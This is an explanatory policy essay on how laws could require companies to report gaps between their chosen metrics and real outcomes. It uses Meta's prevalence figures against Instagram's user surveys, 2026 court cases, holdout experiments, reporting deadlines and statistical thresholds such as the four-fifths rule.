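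Prevalence would miss some harms almost entirely, even if Meta counted views carefully, because it only counts views of content that breaks the rules. Meta's researchers used the term *negative appearance comparison* for content that tends to make people feel worse about their body or looks. This includes ordinary posts about fashion and beauty, which generally break no rules. In the BEEF survey, 19.2% of respondents said that other people's posts on Instagram had made them feel worse about themselves, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimates that this happened to those users an average of about four times in the past week. A drafter who cares about that harm needs a different metric, since it can't be calculated from a count that leaves out most of the posts involved.

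A company can also change its rules. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) notes that the company announced steps in January 2025 to allow more speech on its platforms. When a company permits content it used to ban, the prevalence of rule-breaking content can fall while people's feeds stay the same. A reporting rule could deal with this by fixing the definition of harm, or by requiring the company to calculate prevalence under both the old and new rules for a year after any change.

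The survey is still an imperfect measure. People who have had a bad experience may be more willing to answer, and what one person considers bullying, another may consider a joke. A survey also doesn't show how many exposures the recommendation system caused, which would require a comparison with a holdout group. But when a harm consists largely of how people feel about what they see, there is no obvious way to measure it without asking them.

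### Choosing the period and the population

The states quote survey results that cover different lengths of time. A 2018 study counted 5.1 million Instagram users a day who were exposed to content related to suicide and self-injury. The 2021 figures cover seven days. In another survey, from around September 2020, 35% of Instagram users had experienced some form of "aggression" within 90 days.

The share of users affected depends on the period measured. If 6.7% of users see self-harm content in a week and exposure is independent from day to day, about 1% see it on any one day. (The older figure of 5.1 million is roughly consistent with this, since it is about 1% of the more than 500 million users Instagram had by 2016.) Over a 13-week quarter, 59% would see it at least once. But if the same people see it every week, the quarterly figure stays at 6.7%. A company could therefore report that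 1% of its users are affected, while a critic could describe the same situation as affecting more than half. The rule has to specify the period, and preferably require the company to follow the same users across several weeks, so that readers can tell whether the same people are affected each week.

The choice of population has smaller effects here, and a single prevalence figure for all of Instagram does not show them. Most of the rates were higher among users aged 13 to 15 than among all respondents. In the younger group, 8.4% had seen self-harm content in the past week, against 6.7% overall; 10.8% had been targets of bullying, against 8.1%; and 13% had received unwanted sexual advances, against 11.9%. Witnessing bullying was slightly less common in the younger group, at 27.2% against 28.3%.

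Even subgroup figures need checking. The complaint puts exposure to self-harm content at 9.5% for girls aged 13 to 15, 8.2% for boys, and 8.4% for the age group overall. An unweighted average of the girls' and boys' answers would be 8.4% only if boys gave more than three-quarters of them. Analysts may have weighted the answers, or the age group may include people in neither category. The discrepancy makes little difference to the states' argument, but it would matter if a reporting threshold were 9%.

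### Accurate figures and false impressions

In an opinion published with Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022), the accounting firm EY concluded that Meta's enforcement metrics for the fourth quarter of 2021 were "fairly stated, in all material respects", judged against Meta's specified criteria. The Instagram figures in the complaint are from one quarter earlier. The opinion is good evidence that Meta calculated its metrics as it had promised, but not that prevalence is a good measure of safety, because the auditors took the definition as given.

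Meta's defence is that prevalence and surveys measure different things and that it uses both. The conversion shows that they do measure different things, and it is plausible that Meta uses both, since it circulated TRIPS results to its employees in regular updates. But the states object that the public saw only prevalence. Staff who had both figures could work out that a tiny share of views might mean millions of people, while a parent who read the quarterly report had no survey figure to compare it with.

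Meta also encouraged readers to treat prevalence as a measure of safety. In its 2019 post, it compared prevalence to the concentration of nitrogen dioxide in air, calling it "the internet's equivalent". But air containing 0.05% nitrogen dioxide would be deadly, so a low percentage is not necessarily safe. Regulators can interpret a concentration because they know how much air people breathe and what a given dose does to them. Readers of Meta's report had no equivalent information about posts.

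Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director who was then a consultant for Meta, described the problem in similar terms. On 5 October 2021, he emailed Mark Zuckerberg and three other senior executives about the "gap between Prevalence and TRIPS". According to the complaint, he urged them to stop concentrating on driving down prevalence and work on reducing harmful experiences. Meta continued to publish the reports. If a law had required companies to report material gaps between a metric and an outcome, this email would have been a natural point to ask whether the duty applied.

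The answer would have depended on how much of the gap was real. An outsider has to use the formula and guess at *n*, but a platform can look up which users viewed which posts. It could calculate directly what share of 13- to 15-year-olds viewed at least one rule-breaking post about self-harm in a given week, without assuming independence. Suppose the share was 4%, and 8.4% of the same age group reported seeing self-harm content that week. Converting views into people would have explained a large part of the original discrepancy. The remaining 4.4 points would reflect differences in definition, errors of memory, and posts that Meta's reviewers missed. Reviewers could then check what a sample of respondents had viewed and estimate how much each of these contributed. A threshold should apply to that remainder, because the gap between the raw figures would mostly reflect how many posts people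 view.

The clinic can do the same by following patients instead of bookings. Suppose that before the model, 97 per cent of patients who needed a visit got a booking within three months and 95 per cent got the visit. Afterwards, the figures are 99 and 93 per cent. The gap has grown from 2 percentage points to 6, and the two figures in each pair cover the same patients over the same three months.

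### What the courts have decided

The states' comparison of prevalence with the surveys is still an allegation. American courts have dealt with three large state cases against Meta in 2026, and two ended in verdicts, but the reported findings don't establish whether the prevalence figures were misleading.

A jury in Santa Fe, New Mexico, returned the first verdict on 24 March. According to WXXI News' *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children's mental health and safety* (2026), jurors found that Meta had knowingly damaged children's mental health and had hidden what it knew about their sexual exploitation on its services. They also found that it had made false or misleading statements and engaged in "unconscionable" trade practices, and they set a penalty of $375 million. A judge added $567 million in August, for a total of $942 million. Meta said it would appeal. The verdict supports the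 general claim that Meta knew more about harm to children than it told the public. The state relied heavily on an undercover investigation in which agents posed as children and documented sexual solicitations, and that evidence doesn't depend on how Meta calculated prevalence.

New Mexico won a separate verdict on 25 September, in a case it filed in 2021. The trial centred on Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that obtained data from roughly 87 million Facebook profiles. Accounts of the verdict differ on content moderation. Fortune's *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for over 43 million violations* (2026) reports that the state failed to prove that Facebook had made false claims about removing harmful content. But *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds* (Salvatore, 2026) counts 26 wilful lies, including some about hate speech and misinformation. *'No corporation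 is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) also lists both among the subjects on which Meta misled users.

The accounts are compatible if the jury assessed Facebook's statements separately, accepting the state's case on some statements about hate speech and misinformation but rejecting it on those about removal. This is the most likely reading, and it fits Boston 25 News' later article *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*, which describes the verdict as covering both privacy and content moderation policies.

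Facebook had argued at the trial that it removes 99% of content that violates its standards. This removal rate is yet another unit. It is consistent with the states' allegation in the other case that Meta deletes less than 10% of the bullying that users report, provided that Meta judges most of the reported posts to be within its rules. It also doesn't measure how many people see a post before it comes down. So neither the jury's rejection of the claims about removal nor its findings on hate speech and misinformation show whether prevalence is a sound metric.

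On 21 October Judge Francis Mathew ordered Meta to pay $25 billion. The jury had found 43,899,720 violations, and the legal maximum of $5,000 each would have brought the penalty to about $219.5 billion. The court seems to have counted violations by people reached as well as by statements, since 26 statements average about 1.7 million violations each in a state of just over two million people. Common Dreams' *'Historic Day'* lists the size of the audiences and the duration and repetition of the conduct among the judge's reasons. Meta plans to appeal, and one of its lawyers pointed out that the jury hadn't found that any New Mexican saw the statements or was harmed by them. The penalty is therefore a poor guide to the size of any harm, and drafters shouldn't treat it as a precedent for how many people a metric-outcome gap must affect to be material.

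The comparison between prevalence and the surveys is part of the third case, which opened in federal court in Oakland, California, on 18 August. *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California* (Bansal, 2026) reports that California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey would present their claims to an advisory jury, and that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers would make the final ruling. *Ahead of Opening Statements, Attorney General Bonta Lays Out Case Against Meta* (California Attorney General, 2026) notes that in June the court had refused Meta's request to end the lawsuit without a trial. The refusal means that the states had enough of a case to be heard, but it doesn't establish that their allegations are true.

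Meta settled on 26 August, in the second week, before any verdict, and the judge approved the agreement, as AEI's *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* confirms. Meta will pay up to $17.1 billion, and at least $12.1 billion according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*. Part of the money depends on whether YouTube and TikTok adopt similar safety features and pay a matching sum. Companies settle for many reasons, so the payment isn't evidence that the prevalence figures misled anyone.

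The settlement's audit requirement is more useful to a drafter than the amount. The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports that an independent auditor will assess both how Meta implements its new safety features and how effective they are. EY checked whether Meta had followed its own definitions, but an auditor judging effectiveness will need some measure of what happens to young users, and will face the same choices of unit, population, period and definition.

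Consumer-protection law penalises misleading statements, so a company that publishes a flattering metric but withholds a worrying survey runs a legal risk. The lawsuits therefore give companies an incentive to publish both, but also to stop running such surveys.

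## Making sure the outcome is measured, and deciding when the clock starts

A duty to report known gaps would give companies a reason not to look for them. Suppose two clinics install the same scheduling model, and at each one 200 more patients a year go without a visit. The first clinic follows up its patients, discovers the rise and has to report it, so the health authority sends inspectors. The second counts only bookings, so it doesn't know about the gap, reports nothing and isn't inspected.

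Internal research can also become evidence against the company that did it. Minnesota's *Brief in Support of Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026), which defends a state law on social media health warnings, accuses platforms of publicly claiming to be safe despite what their own studies show. That accusation would be harder to make against a platform that had never done such studies.

In their stress test, Gomez and colleagues found that reporting triggers depend on data and definitions that must already exist, and that a threshold is useless if nobody holds the data it refers to. Sidhu and colleagues count the lack of standard monitoring requirements among the most significant gaps in how governments and companies handle AI incidents. A drafter therefore has to settle who will measure the outcome before deciding how large a gap between metric and outcome should count as material.

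### Three ways to make sure someone looks

The most direct remedy is to require companies to measure outcomes whether or not they suspect a problem. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), a report on the systems that choose what people see online, proposes that platforms run continuous holdout experiments of at least 12 months, publish the aggregate results and have a third party audit them every year. Each platform would start a new holdout group each year, freeze the design that group sees, and compare the group with other users on retention, survey responses, and measures of harm or benefit such as well-being. In a summary for policymakers, the Institute adds that platforms should measure and publish harms to at-risk groups.

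Long experiments are expensive, and a change that users come to value may look like a failure in its first months. But large platforms already run thousands of experiments a year, and many keep a holdout group, so the duty would mostly require them to extend and publish work they already do. The burden would be heavier for a clinic that has bought one model, so in that case it makes more sense to put the duty on the vendor, who can compare results across all its customers.

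The main weakness is that the company controls both groups. If engineers stop retraining the models that serve the holdout group, its feed gets worse and the current version looks good by comparison. *Better Feeds* would therefore let auditors examine the design of both systems and who is in the holdout group.

A less demanding remedy is a "should have known" standard, which treats a company as knowing whatever a reasonable company would have found out. The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4380* (2026), a bill on recommendation systems, counts a user as a minor if the company "knows or should know" that they are one. This works for age because a child's account usually contains clues, but a gap that emerges slowly may leave none until someone compares two groups of people. And if no clinic follows up its patients, a court may well conclude that a reasonable clinic wouldn't have known about the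 gap either.

The standard works better where a company has ignored warnings. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The standard also works better alongside a duty to measure, because a court can then ask what the required measurement would have shown.

The third option is for outsiders to measure the outcome. The health authority can calculate missed visits from referral and hospital records, even if the clinic doesn't track them. For platforms, regulators can survey the public, as Australia's eSafety Commissioner and Britain's Ofcom have done. Researchers have also used browser extensions to reorder people's feeds and study how they react. But these experiments reach only people who install the extension, and a survey without a comparison group can't separate a platform's effects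 from other influences. Outsiders also depend on data that companies can withdraw, and according to *Better Feeds*, several platforms have reduced access in recent years.

The choice depends mostly on who can obtain the evidence. When public records contain the outcome, as at the clinic, measurement by outsiders is cheaper and harder to manipulate. When only the company can randomly assign people to groups, the law probably has to require it to.

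### How a holdout produces a figure to report

Instagram's 2021 BEEF survey, the source of many of the rates in the previous section, included a holdout comparison. Slides from Instagram (2024), made public as a court exhibit, describe the design. The survey covered 22 issues, from bullying to seeing too many ads. Each respondent answered questions about five of them, chosen at random. This kept the survey short, but it meant that only a fraction of respondents answered about any one issue. For each issue, they could say they had experienced it in the last seven days, longer ago, or never.

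Some respondents were using the current version of Instagram, which the company calls *production*. Others were in a holdout group that appears not to have received the changes Instagram's well-being teams made in the first half of 2021. The researchers chose a sample large enough to detect a difference of one percentage point between the groups.

A company could report the difference between the two groups' rates. If 9 per cent of production users and 7.5 per cent of holdout users had a bad experience in the past week (invented numbers), the changes raised the rate by 1.5 points, or 1.5 million people for every 100 million users. It could report this figure next to the change in its own metric over the same period, such as a 2 per cent rise in time spent.

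In the actual survey, production users were less likely than holdout users to report being bothered by violent or disturbing images or having trouble posting, but more likely to report concerns about how Instagram might use their data. All three differences remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. Without that correction, testing 22 issues at the usual 5 per cent level would, on average, produce about one false difference by chance.

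A reporting rule should reveal side effects like the privacy result, but this design would have missed many others. Instagram asked both groups about an issue only if one of the teams was working on it. It asked only the production group about the remaining issues, so it had no answers to compare theirs with. If a change had made users feel worse about their bodies while no team was working on that problem, the comparison couldn't have shown it. A duty to measure should therefore list the harms and require companies to ask both groups about all of them.

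This holdout seems to have measured the effect of well-being work. But to find a gap between its metric and real outcomes, a company has to withhold from the holdout group the changes it made to raise the metric.

### What holdouts miss

On a social network, the treatment of one group often affects the other, which violates an assumption of holdout comparisons. If 1% of users are in the holdout, people outside it post nearly everything those users see. In Instagram's survey, 93.8% of unwanted sexual advances came from people the respondent didn't know, and 68.6% arrived in direct messages. If a redesign made it easier for strangers to message each other, holdout users would receive many of the extra messages too, so the difference between the groups would understate the harm, perhaps by a lot.

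The clinic has the same problem, because patients on the old calendar wait behind the double-booked ones in the same waiting room. The usual solution is to randomise larger units, such as whole clinics or towns, which reduces spillover but requires many more people for the same precision.

A holdout also can't detect harm that began before it did. If a feed was already making users miserable when the holdout started, both groups have that feed and the difference between them is zero. *Better Feeds* recommends starting a new group each year, which can hide harm that builds up over several years. Suppose annual changes raise the rate of a harm by 0.5 points a year. After six years the rate is 3 points higher, but no annual report has shown a difference of more than 0.5. Companies could keep some groups for several years, or remove a feature from a group altogether. Meta and Twitter have both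 published results from holdouts that removed a feature for years. Meta withheld advertisements, and Twitter withheld personalised feeds.

Some groups in a survey are too small to analyse. Instagram's researchers wanted to study people who create content for an audience, but the two most advanced categories contained only 51 and 9 respondents. Even after merging these with a category of 698, the researchers considered the answers to one follow-up question too few for firm conclusions. The survey asked about age last, so only the 67.5% of respondents who finished it gave an age. A rule meant to protect 13-year-olds should require companies to sample enough of them and to ask their age first.

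The ethical objection applies mainly to safety features. If a company develops a tool that reduces suicidal thoughts, few people would want it to deny the tool to a million users for a year to publish a cleaner comparison. *Better Feeds* would let platforms give such changes to everyone if they aim to prevent direct and immediate harm and don't increase engagement or revenue. The second condition limits abuse, since a company could otherwise call almost any change a safety feature. But platforms would also have to withhold a safety feature from the holdout group if people enjoyed it enough to increase engagement. And the exempt features would have no comparison group to show whether they work. A short trial that ends as soon as the benefit is clear seems better than a full year or no test.

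### Laws and bills on publishing experiments

Minnesota already has a law that requires platforms to publish experiments. The legislature passed the Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act in 2024, and the text is in the Minnesota Legislature's *Transparency Requirements for Social Media Platforms* (2025). A platform must post a description of every product experiment on 1,000 or more users, including the conditions and some of the results. The results it has to publish are those on how much users view or engage with three kinds of content:

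- content that users indicate is of high or low quality
- content that does or doesn't comply with users' stated preferences
- content that breaks the platform's rules

The law's wording is narrower than *Better Feeds* suggests when it describes the law as covering any negative effects of experiments. The law doesn't mention sleep, distress or any other effect on users beyond what they view and engage with. If it had applied to Instagram's 2021 holdout, it might have required the company to publish the improvement on violent images but not the increase in privacy concerns. The law also has no materiality test and doesn't require anyone to run an experiment, so companies still have an incentive not to look for negative effects.

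The law took effect on 1 July 2025, as the Star Tribune's *‘Speech-police regime’* reported. The trade association NetChoice (2025) had sued to block it the day before, arguing that it compels speech in violation of the First Amendment, takes trade secrets without compensation and demands data from far beyond Minnesota. The state agreed not to enforce the law against NetChoice's members, which include Google, Meta and Snap, until the court rules on an injunction, according to MediaPost. The judge had not ruled by 29 April 2026, when MPR News' *Tech industry sues to stop Minnesota’s social media health warning law* (2026) covered a separate NetChoice lawsuit. The largest platforms have therefore had little reason to comply. The Minnesota Legislature nevertheless kept the experiment clause when it amended the section in *H.F.No. 4138*, which takes effect on 1 July 2027.

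Courts elsewhere disagree about similar laws. In August 2026 a federal judge in New York upheld a state law that makes platforms disclose their content moderation policies, according to Mondaq's *S.D.N.Y. Upholds New York’s Social Media Content Moderation Disclosure Law* (2026). The judge considered the disclosures "purely factual and uncontroversial", unlike a company's opinions about its policies or its reasons for adopting them. A federal appeals court had reached the opposite conclusion in 2024 on a nearly identical Californian law. Neither ruling binds the court in Minnesota. Experimental results are closer to facts than to opinions, so the experiment clause has a reasonable chance of being upheld under the New York approach, possibly a better one than the same law's requirement that platforms explain how they assess the quality of content.

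Newer bills go further and require holdouts. The Knight-Georgetown Institute published its *Better Feeds Model Bill* in November 2025. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3454* and Minnesota's SF 4380 define holdout groups in almost the same words. SF 4380, introduced in March 2026, would require platforms to keep at least one holdout group for 12 months or more, publish its results every year beside those for all other users, and pay for an independent audit. It would also make them disclose the metrics they use to evaluate product teams, so readers would have both the metric and the outcome. The bill counts only people in Minnesota as users, which may answer part of NetChoice's objection about global data.

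Users could claim at least $5,000 each per violation. If a court treated a missing holdout as a violation against every user, a platform with a million users in Minnesota would owe at least $5 billion. A penalty that large would remove the incentive to avoid measuring outcomes, because reporting a gap would rarely cost as much.

SF 4380 would let a platform tune its recommendation system on the same number it has to publish, a flaw that drafters should avoid copying. The annual disclosure consists of "long-term user value metrics", which each platform chooses for itself and bases on sources such as user surveys. The bill also requires platforms to configure their recommendation systems to maximise one or more of those metrics by default. A metric used this way would no longer be an independent outcome measure. The bill could avoid this by barring platforms from tuning on at least one published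 measure, preferably one chosen by the regulator.

### When the clock starts

Once a company has a measurement, the law has to specify when the time limit for reporting begins. It could begin at the first sign of a gap, when someone confirms it, or when the company decides it is material. The detailed timetable of Instagram's survey can show how much the choice matters. Suppose a law had made the rise in privacy concerns reportable within 15 days, the general limit in both the EU's AI Act and SB 53.

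Data collection ended on 8 July 2021. The researcher finished cleaning the data on 6 September, began the analysis the next day and hoped to complete a draft about two weeks later. Meetings to share the findings with other teams were due to start on 4 October. Two dates in the table are assumed: 21 September for the completed draft and 15 December for the quarterly meeting at which a committee judged materiality.

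| The clock starts when | Start | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| the last survey answers arrive (first signal) | 8 July | 23 July |
| the draft analysis is complete (confirmed gap) | 21 September | 6 October |
| a committee decides that the gap is material | 15 December | 30 December |

The same fact would reach the regulator more than five months later under the last rule than under the first.

Starting the clock at the first signal is the fastest option but would produce many false alarms. On 23 July the researcher had not yet weighted the data or finished cleaning it, and either step could have made some of the apparent differences disappear. Starting at confirmation gives better reports, but the company decides when a finding is confirmed. Instagram originally planned to start the analysis on 26 July, but it began six weeks later. Nothing in the slides suggests bad faith, but under this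 rule an ordinary delay in a research project would have pushed back the legal deadline by the same six weeks.

A company that wanted to delay would have easier methods. It could call the findings preliminary and wait for a second survey. Instagram planned to launch one on 16 December, and if that had taken as long as the first, the confirmed result would have arrived in early March 2022 and the report would have been due later that month. The company could also give each team only the findings on its own issues, so that nobody saw the whole pattern. The rule therefore has to define whose knowledge starts the clock. An analyst's knowledge would start it in September, but if the rule required a senior executive's, the company could delay the start by not briefing one.

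Of the events that could start the reporting clock, a materiality decision is the easiest to postpone, because the company can leave the item off the agenda. A drafter who wants the company to decide materiality should also set a deadline for that decision, counted from the first signal of a gap or from its confirmation.

A more reliable solution is to start the clock at an event that doesn't depend on what anyone knows. H.F. 4138 does this for age checks. Once a new account holder has spent 25 hours on a platform within six months, the platform has 14 days to estimate their age, whether or not anyone there suspects they are a child. For outcome measurements, the event could be the end of data collection. A limit of 90 days from 8 July would have made Instagram's report due on 6 October, the same day as under the confirmed-gap rule, but a slow analysis couldn't have postponed it. Starting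 the clock at such an event also works for standing conditions, which have no first day to count from.

A fixed limit of 90 days would be too slow for a severe harm. The law could also require a brief early notice when the first signal suggests death or serious injury, with the full analysis to follow, much as the AI Act lets providers file an incomplete report first. The regulator would also have to fix the survey dates in advance, because if the clock starts when data collection ends, a late survey delays the deadline. Instagram's survey went out on 30 June, 16 days later than planned.

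## How large a gap should count

Once a company has comparable measurements, the drafter has to decide how large a difference the company must report. "At least 1 percentage point", "at least 20 per cent worse" and "statistically significant" measure different things, so each can cover gaps that the others miss.

### Four measures of size

Suppose the vendor of the scheduling model runs a trial across all its clinics, with 200,000 patients on the old calendar and 200,000 booked by the model. Booking logs cover every patient, but the vendor can match hospital records for only 2,000 patients in each group and surveys only 600 in each about their waits. These figures are invented.

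| Outcome | Old calendar | Model | Patients measured per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waited more than 30 minutes | 20% | 24% | 600 |
| Phoned to change a booking | 10% | 10.5% | 200,000 |
| No visit within three months | 5% | 7% | 2,000 |
| Emergency admission | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2,000 |

The vendor could describe the size of each gap in four ways. The *absolute difference* is one rate minus the other, and the *ratio* is one rate divided by the other. *Statistical significance* is about whether chance could explain the difference. A common test divides the difference by its standard error, the typical size of chance variation, and treats a result above 1.96 as significant at the 5% level. A *harm-weighted difference* multiplies the number of extra cases by a weight for how bad each case is. In this example, a long wait or a phone call has a weight of 1, a missed visit 20 and an emergency admission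 100.

| Outcome | Absolute difference | Ratio | Difference in standard errors | Weighted harm per 10,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waited more than 30 minutes | 4 points | 1.2 | 1.7 | 400 |
| Phoned to change a booking | 0.5 points | 1.05 | 5.2 | 50 |
| No visit within three months | 2 points | 1.4 | 2.7 | 4,000 |
| Emergency admission | 0.2 points | 3 | 1.4 | 2,000 |

Each measure ranks a different outcome first. Long waits have the largest absolute difference, admissions the largest ratio, phone calls the strongest statistical significance and missed visits the most weighted harm. A rule based on significance alone would have the vendor report the phone calls and leave out the admissions.

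The absolute difference is the easiest to convert into a number of people, but it treats a long wait and an emergency admission as equally bad. A ratio draws attention to rare harms, which are often the severe ones, but it is unstable when the harm is rare. The ratio of 3 here comes from six admissions against two. A ratio also depends on whether the vendor reports the patients who miss out or those who get their visit. The share who miss out rose by 40 per cent, while the share who get their visit fell by only 2 per cent, from 95 to 93 per cent.

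Weighted harm comes closest to what a health authority cares about. In *Jones v. City of Boston*, a federal appeals court ruling on employment discrimination, Kayatta (2014) argues for considering severity because a small percentage increase in a drug's mild side effects may be acceptable, while the same increase in deaths may justify withdrawing it. The weights are a judgement, though, and they can decide the result. If an admission had a weight above 200 instead of 100, the weighted harm from admissions would exceed that from missed visits. The regulator should therefore set the weights, and do so before anyone sees the data.

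### Why significance alone is a poor trigger

Whether a gap is significant depends on how many people someone measured as well as on the size of the gap. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true rates in the two groups. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, which allows a false alarm one time in twenty when there is no real difference. The 0.84 gives the test 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of finding the difference if it is real.

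To detect a rise from 10% to 11%, a company needs about 14,700 people in each group. To detect a rise from 10% to 10.1%, it needs about 1.4 million. The formula for sample size divides by the square of the difference, so a gap one-tenth the size takes about a hundred times as many people.

A platform that compares two groups of 100 million users could detect a rise from 10% to about 10.012%. If the outcome is seeing the same advertisement twice, regulators don't need to know about a rise that small. In a similar example from Kayatta, a coin lands on tails in 50.1% of a million flips. The result is statistically significant, but it amounts to one extra tail per thousand flips.

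Small organisations have the opposite problem. Detecting the clinic's rise from 5 to 7 per cent takes about 2,200 patients in each group. A practice with 1,000 patients a year, split evenly, would have about a one in four chance of detecting it within a year. Most such practices would have nothing to report, even if the model harmed their patients as much as everyone else's. A significance trigger also gives a company a reason to measure fewer people.

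In 2011, the Supreme Court rejected statistical significance as a precondition for disclosure under American securities law in *Matrixx*. Testing for significance still helps prevent false alarms, but a reporting rule also needs a minimum gap size.

### Requiring a minimum important difference

Medical researchers often specify a *minimum important difference*, the smallest change that would matter to patients. A reporting rule can combine this minimum with a *confidence interval*, the range of true gaps reasonably compatible with the data. A 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the measured gap to 1.96 above it. The company reports the gap if the whole interval lies above the minimum.

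The weights can convert a single minimum into a minimum gap for each harm. If the health authority sets the single minimum at 2,000 units of weighted harm per 10,000 patients, the minimum gap is 1 percentage point for missed visits, 0.2 points for emergency admissions, and 20 points for long waits or phone calls.

| Outcome | Minimum | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waited more than 30 minutes | 20 points | −0.7 to 8.7 points | Too small to report |
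| Phoned to change a booking | 20 points | 0.3 to 0.7 points | Too small to report |
| No visit within three months | 1 point | 0.5 to 3.5 points | Inconclusive |
| Emergency admission | 0.2 points | −0.1 to 0.5 points | Inconclusive |

The phone calls no longer trigger a report, even though they are the most statistically significant result. The missed visits don't trigger one yet either, because the true rise could be as small as 0.5 points, which is below the 1-point minimum. To find the sample size that gives an 80% chance that the whole interval is above the minimum, the vendor would replace (*p*₂ − *p*₁) in the formula with the amount by which the true gap exceeds the minimum. That amount is 1 point instead of 2, so the vendor would need about 8,800 patients in each group instead of 2,200.

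The minimum therefore stops large platforms from reporting trivial gaps but makes a small clinic even less likely to report. A gap exactly equal to the minimum would trigger a report only about 2.5% of the time, so the authority should set the minimum well below the gaps it most wants reported.

The rule also has to cover inconclusive results. If a company can treat an inconclusive result as a clean one, it gains from measuring badly. The drafter could instead require a report unless the whole interval lies below the minimum, which would reward companies for measuring well. But almost every small clinic would then have to report, and the authority would learn little from so many inconclusive reports.

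A better solution is to make the vendor pool results from all its clinics and keep measuring until the interval falls entirely on one side of the minimum or reaches a width the authority has specified. In this trial, the vendor could do that by matching more of the hospital records. For deaths and other severe harms, waiting for a conclusive result would be hard to defend, so a few unexplained cases should be enough to require a brief early notice.

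### The four-fifths rule

American employment law has the best-known numeric threshold for a gap between two groups. Under Equal Employment Opportunity Commission guidelines (EEOC 2024), federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of *adverse impact*. If an employer hires 20% of white applicants and 14% of black applicants, the ratio is 70%, which is below the threshold. The rule is only a precedent for metric-outcome gaps, because it compares groups of people rather than a metric and an outcome.

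Little evidence supports the four-fifths figure. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, traced it to Californian guidance from 1972 but found no official explanation for it. According to an anecdotal account they cite, some of the guidance's writers wanted 70% and others 90%, so they settled on 80%. The writers would have preferred a statistical test, but the staff who had to enforce the guidance couldn't carry one out. When four federal agencies adopted the rule in 1978, the Commission had an estimated 80,000 investigations a year and needed a way to choose among them, so the figure was a convenient screen, like accountants' 5% rule of thumb.

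A ratio test is unreliable in small groups unless it requires a minimum sample. Raghavan and Kim's *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* compares two firms that each hire 30% of men and 20% of women, one with 100 applicants of each sex and the other with 10. Women's hiring rate is 67% of men's at both firms, but if the small firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the four-fifths rule would have shown an adverse impact on men. The larger firm's result is stronger evidence, though the difference is about 1.6 standard errors, which is not statistically significant.

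*Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact* (Roth, Bobko and Switzer, 2006) reports simulations in which the rule often indicated adverse impact when the groups had no underlying difference. A simple calculation shows that if every applicant in two groups of 50 has a 20% chance of selection, the lower selection rate will be less than four-fifths of the higher one more than half the time.

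In large groups the rule can miss serious harm, as the Boston case shows. From 1999 to 2006, the city's police department tested officers' hair for cocaine. Of 4,222 tests of black officers and cadets, 55 (1.3%) were positive, compared with 30 of 10,885 (0.3%) for white officers and cadets. Officers who tested positive lost their jobs unless they accepted rehabilitation and an unpaid suspension. The plaintiffs argued that the test produced false positives with hair types common among black people, which the department denied.

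Black officers were nearly five times as likely as white officers to test positive, although the absolute difference was 1 percentage point. The combined difference was more than seven standard deviations from what chance would predict. But about 99% of black officers and nearly 100% of white officers passed, so the department easily met the four-fifths rule on pass rates. The trial court accepted the argument based on pass rates, but the appeals court reversed the decision, holding that a plaintiff doesn't have to show that a statistically significant disparity is also large.

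Kayatta, who wrote the opinion, uses a hypothetical department to show how arbitrary the four-fifths rule can be. If the department fired 90 of its 500 black officers and none of its 1,200 white officers, 82% of the black officers would keep their jobs, so the rule would show no adverse impact. If it gave raises to 12 white officers and 3 black officers, the rule would show an adverse impact, because the 0.6% rate for black officers is less than four-fifths of the 1% rate for white officers. Comparing firing rates instead would fix the first result, but the department would then fail the test by firing one black officer and no white officers.

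The court had three reasons to want a size requirement: the Commission's guidelines refer to practical as well as statistical significance, a very small disparity is unlikely to reflect hidden intent, and it is hard to show that an alternative would reduce such a disparity. But the judges knew of no objective way to decide when a disparity is large enough. They also thought two safeguards would largely serve the same purpose: small disparities are rarely significant without a large sample, and the employer can still defend its practice as a business necessity. The First Circuit wrote in a later opinion in the case that the officers had established only the first of three steps.

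Neither safeguard works well in a reporting rule for AI. A large platform always has a large sample, and it would report to the regulator before any court considered whether the practice was justified. An AI reporting rule therefore needs a minimum gap size, which the court could do without, and a legislature or regulator can set one in advance for each type of harm.

The guidelines allow exceptions to the 80% figure, and these are more useful to a drafter than the figure itself. A smaller difference can count if it is both statistically and practically significant, while a larger one may not if it rests on small numbers and isn't statistically significant. When one employer's numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies can consider results over a longer period or from similar uses elsewhere, which is close to pooling results across clinics. If an employer hasn't kept the required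 data, the agencies may in some cases infer adverse impact.

Software developers have tended to copy the 80% ratio without its exceptions. Watkins and Chen found that popular toolkits for testing AI fairness use it as if it were the legal definition of discrimination. The Commission warned in 2023 that an AI hiring tool could meet the rule and still be unlawful, as Mondaq's *EEOC Takes On Title VII And AI* reported.

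The rule may soon disappear from federal guidance. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, concludes that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they provide for liability for unequal effects regardless of likely intent, and so push employers to consider race in their decisions. On 16 October 2026, the Commission sent the White House, for review, a final rule rescinding the guidelines' interpretive parts, according to the National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026). The Commission planned to complete the final rule in November and have it take effect in January 2027, but does not appear to have published it yet. Employees could still sue under the Civil Rights Act itself.

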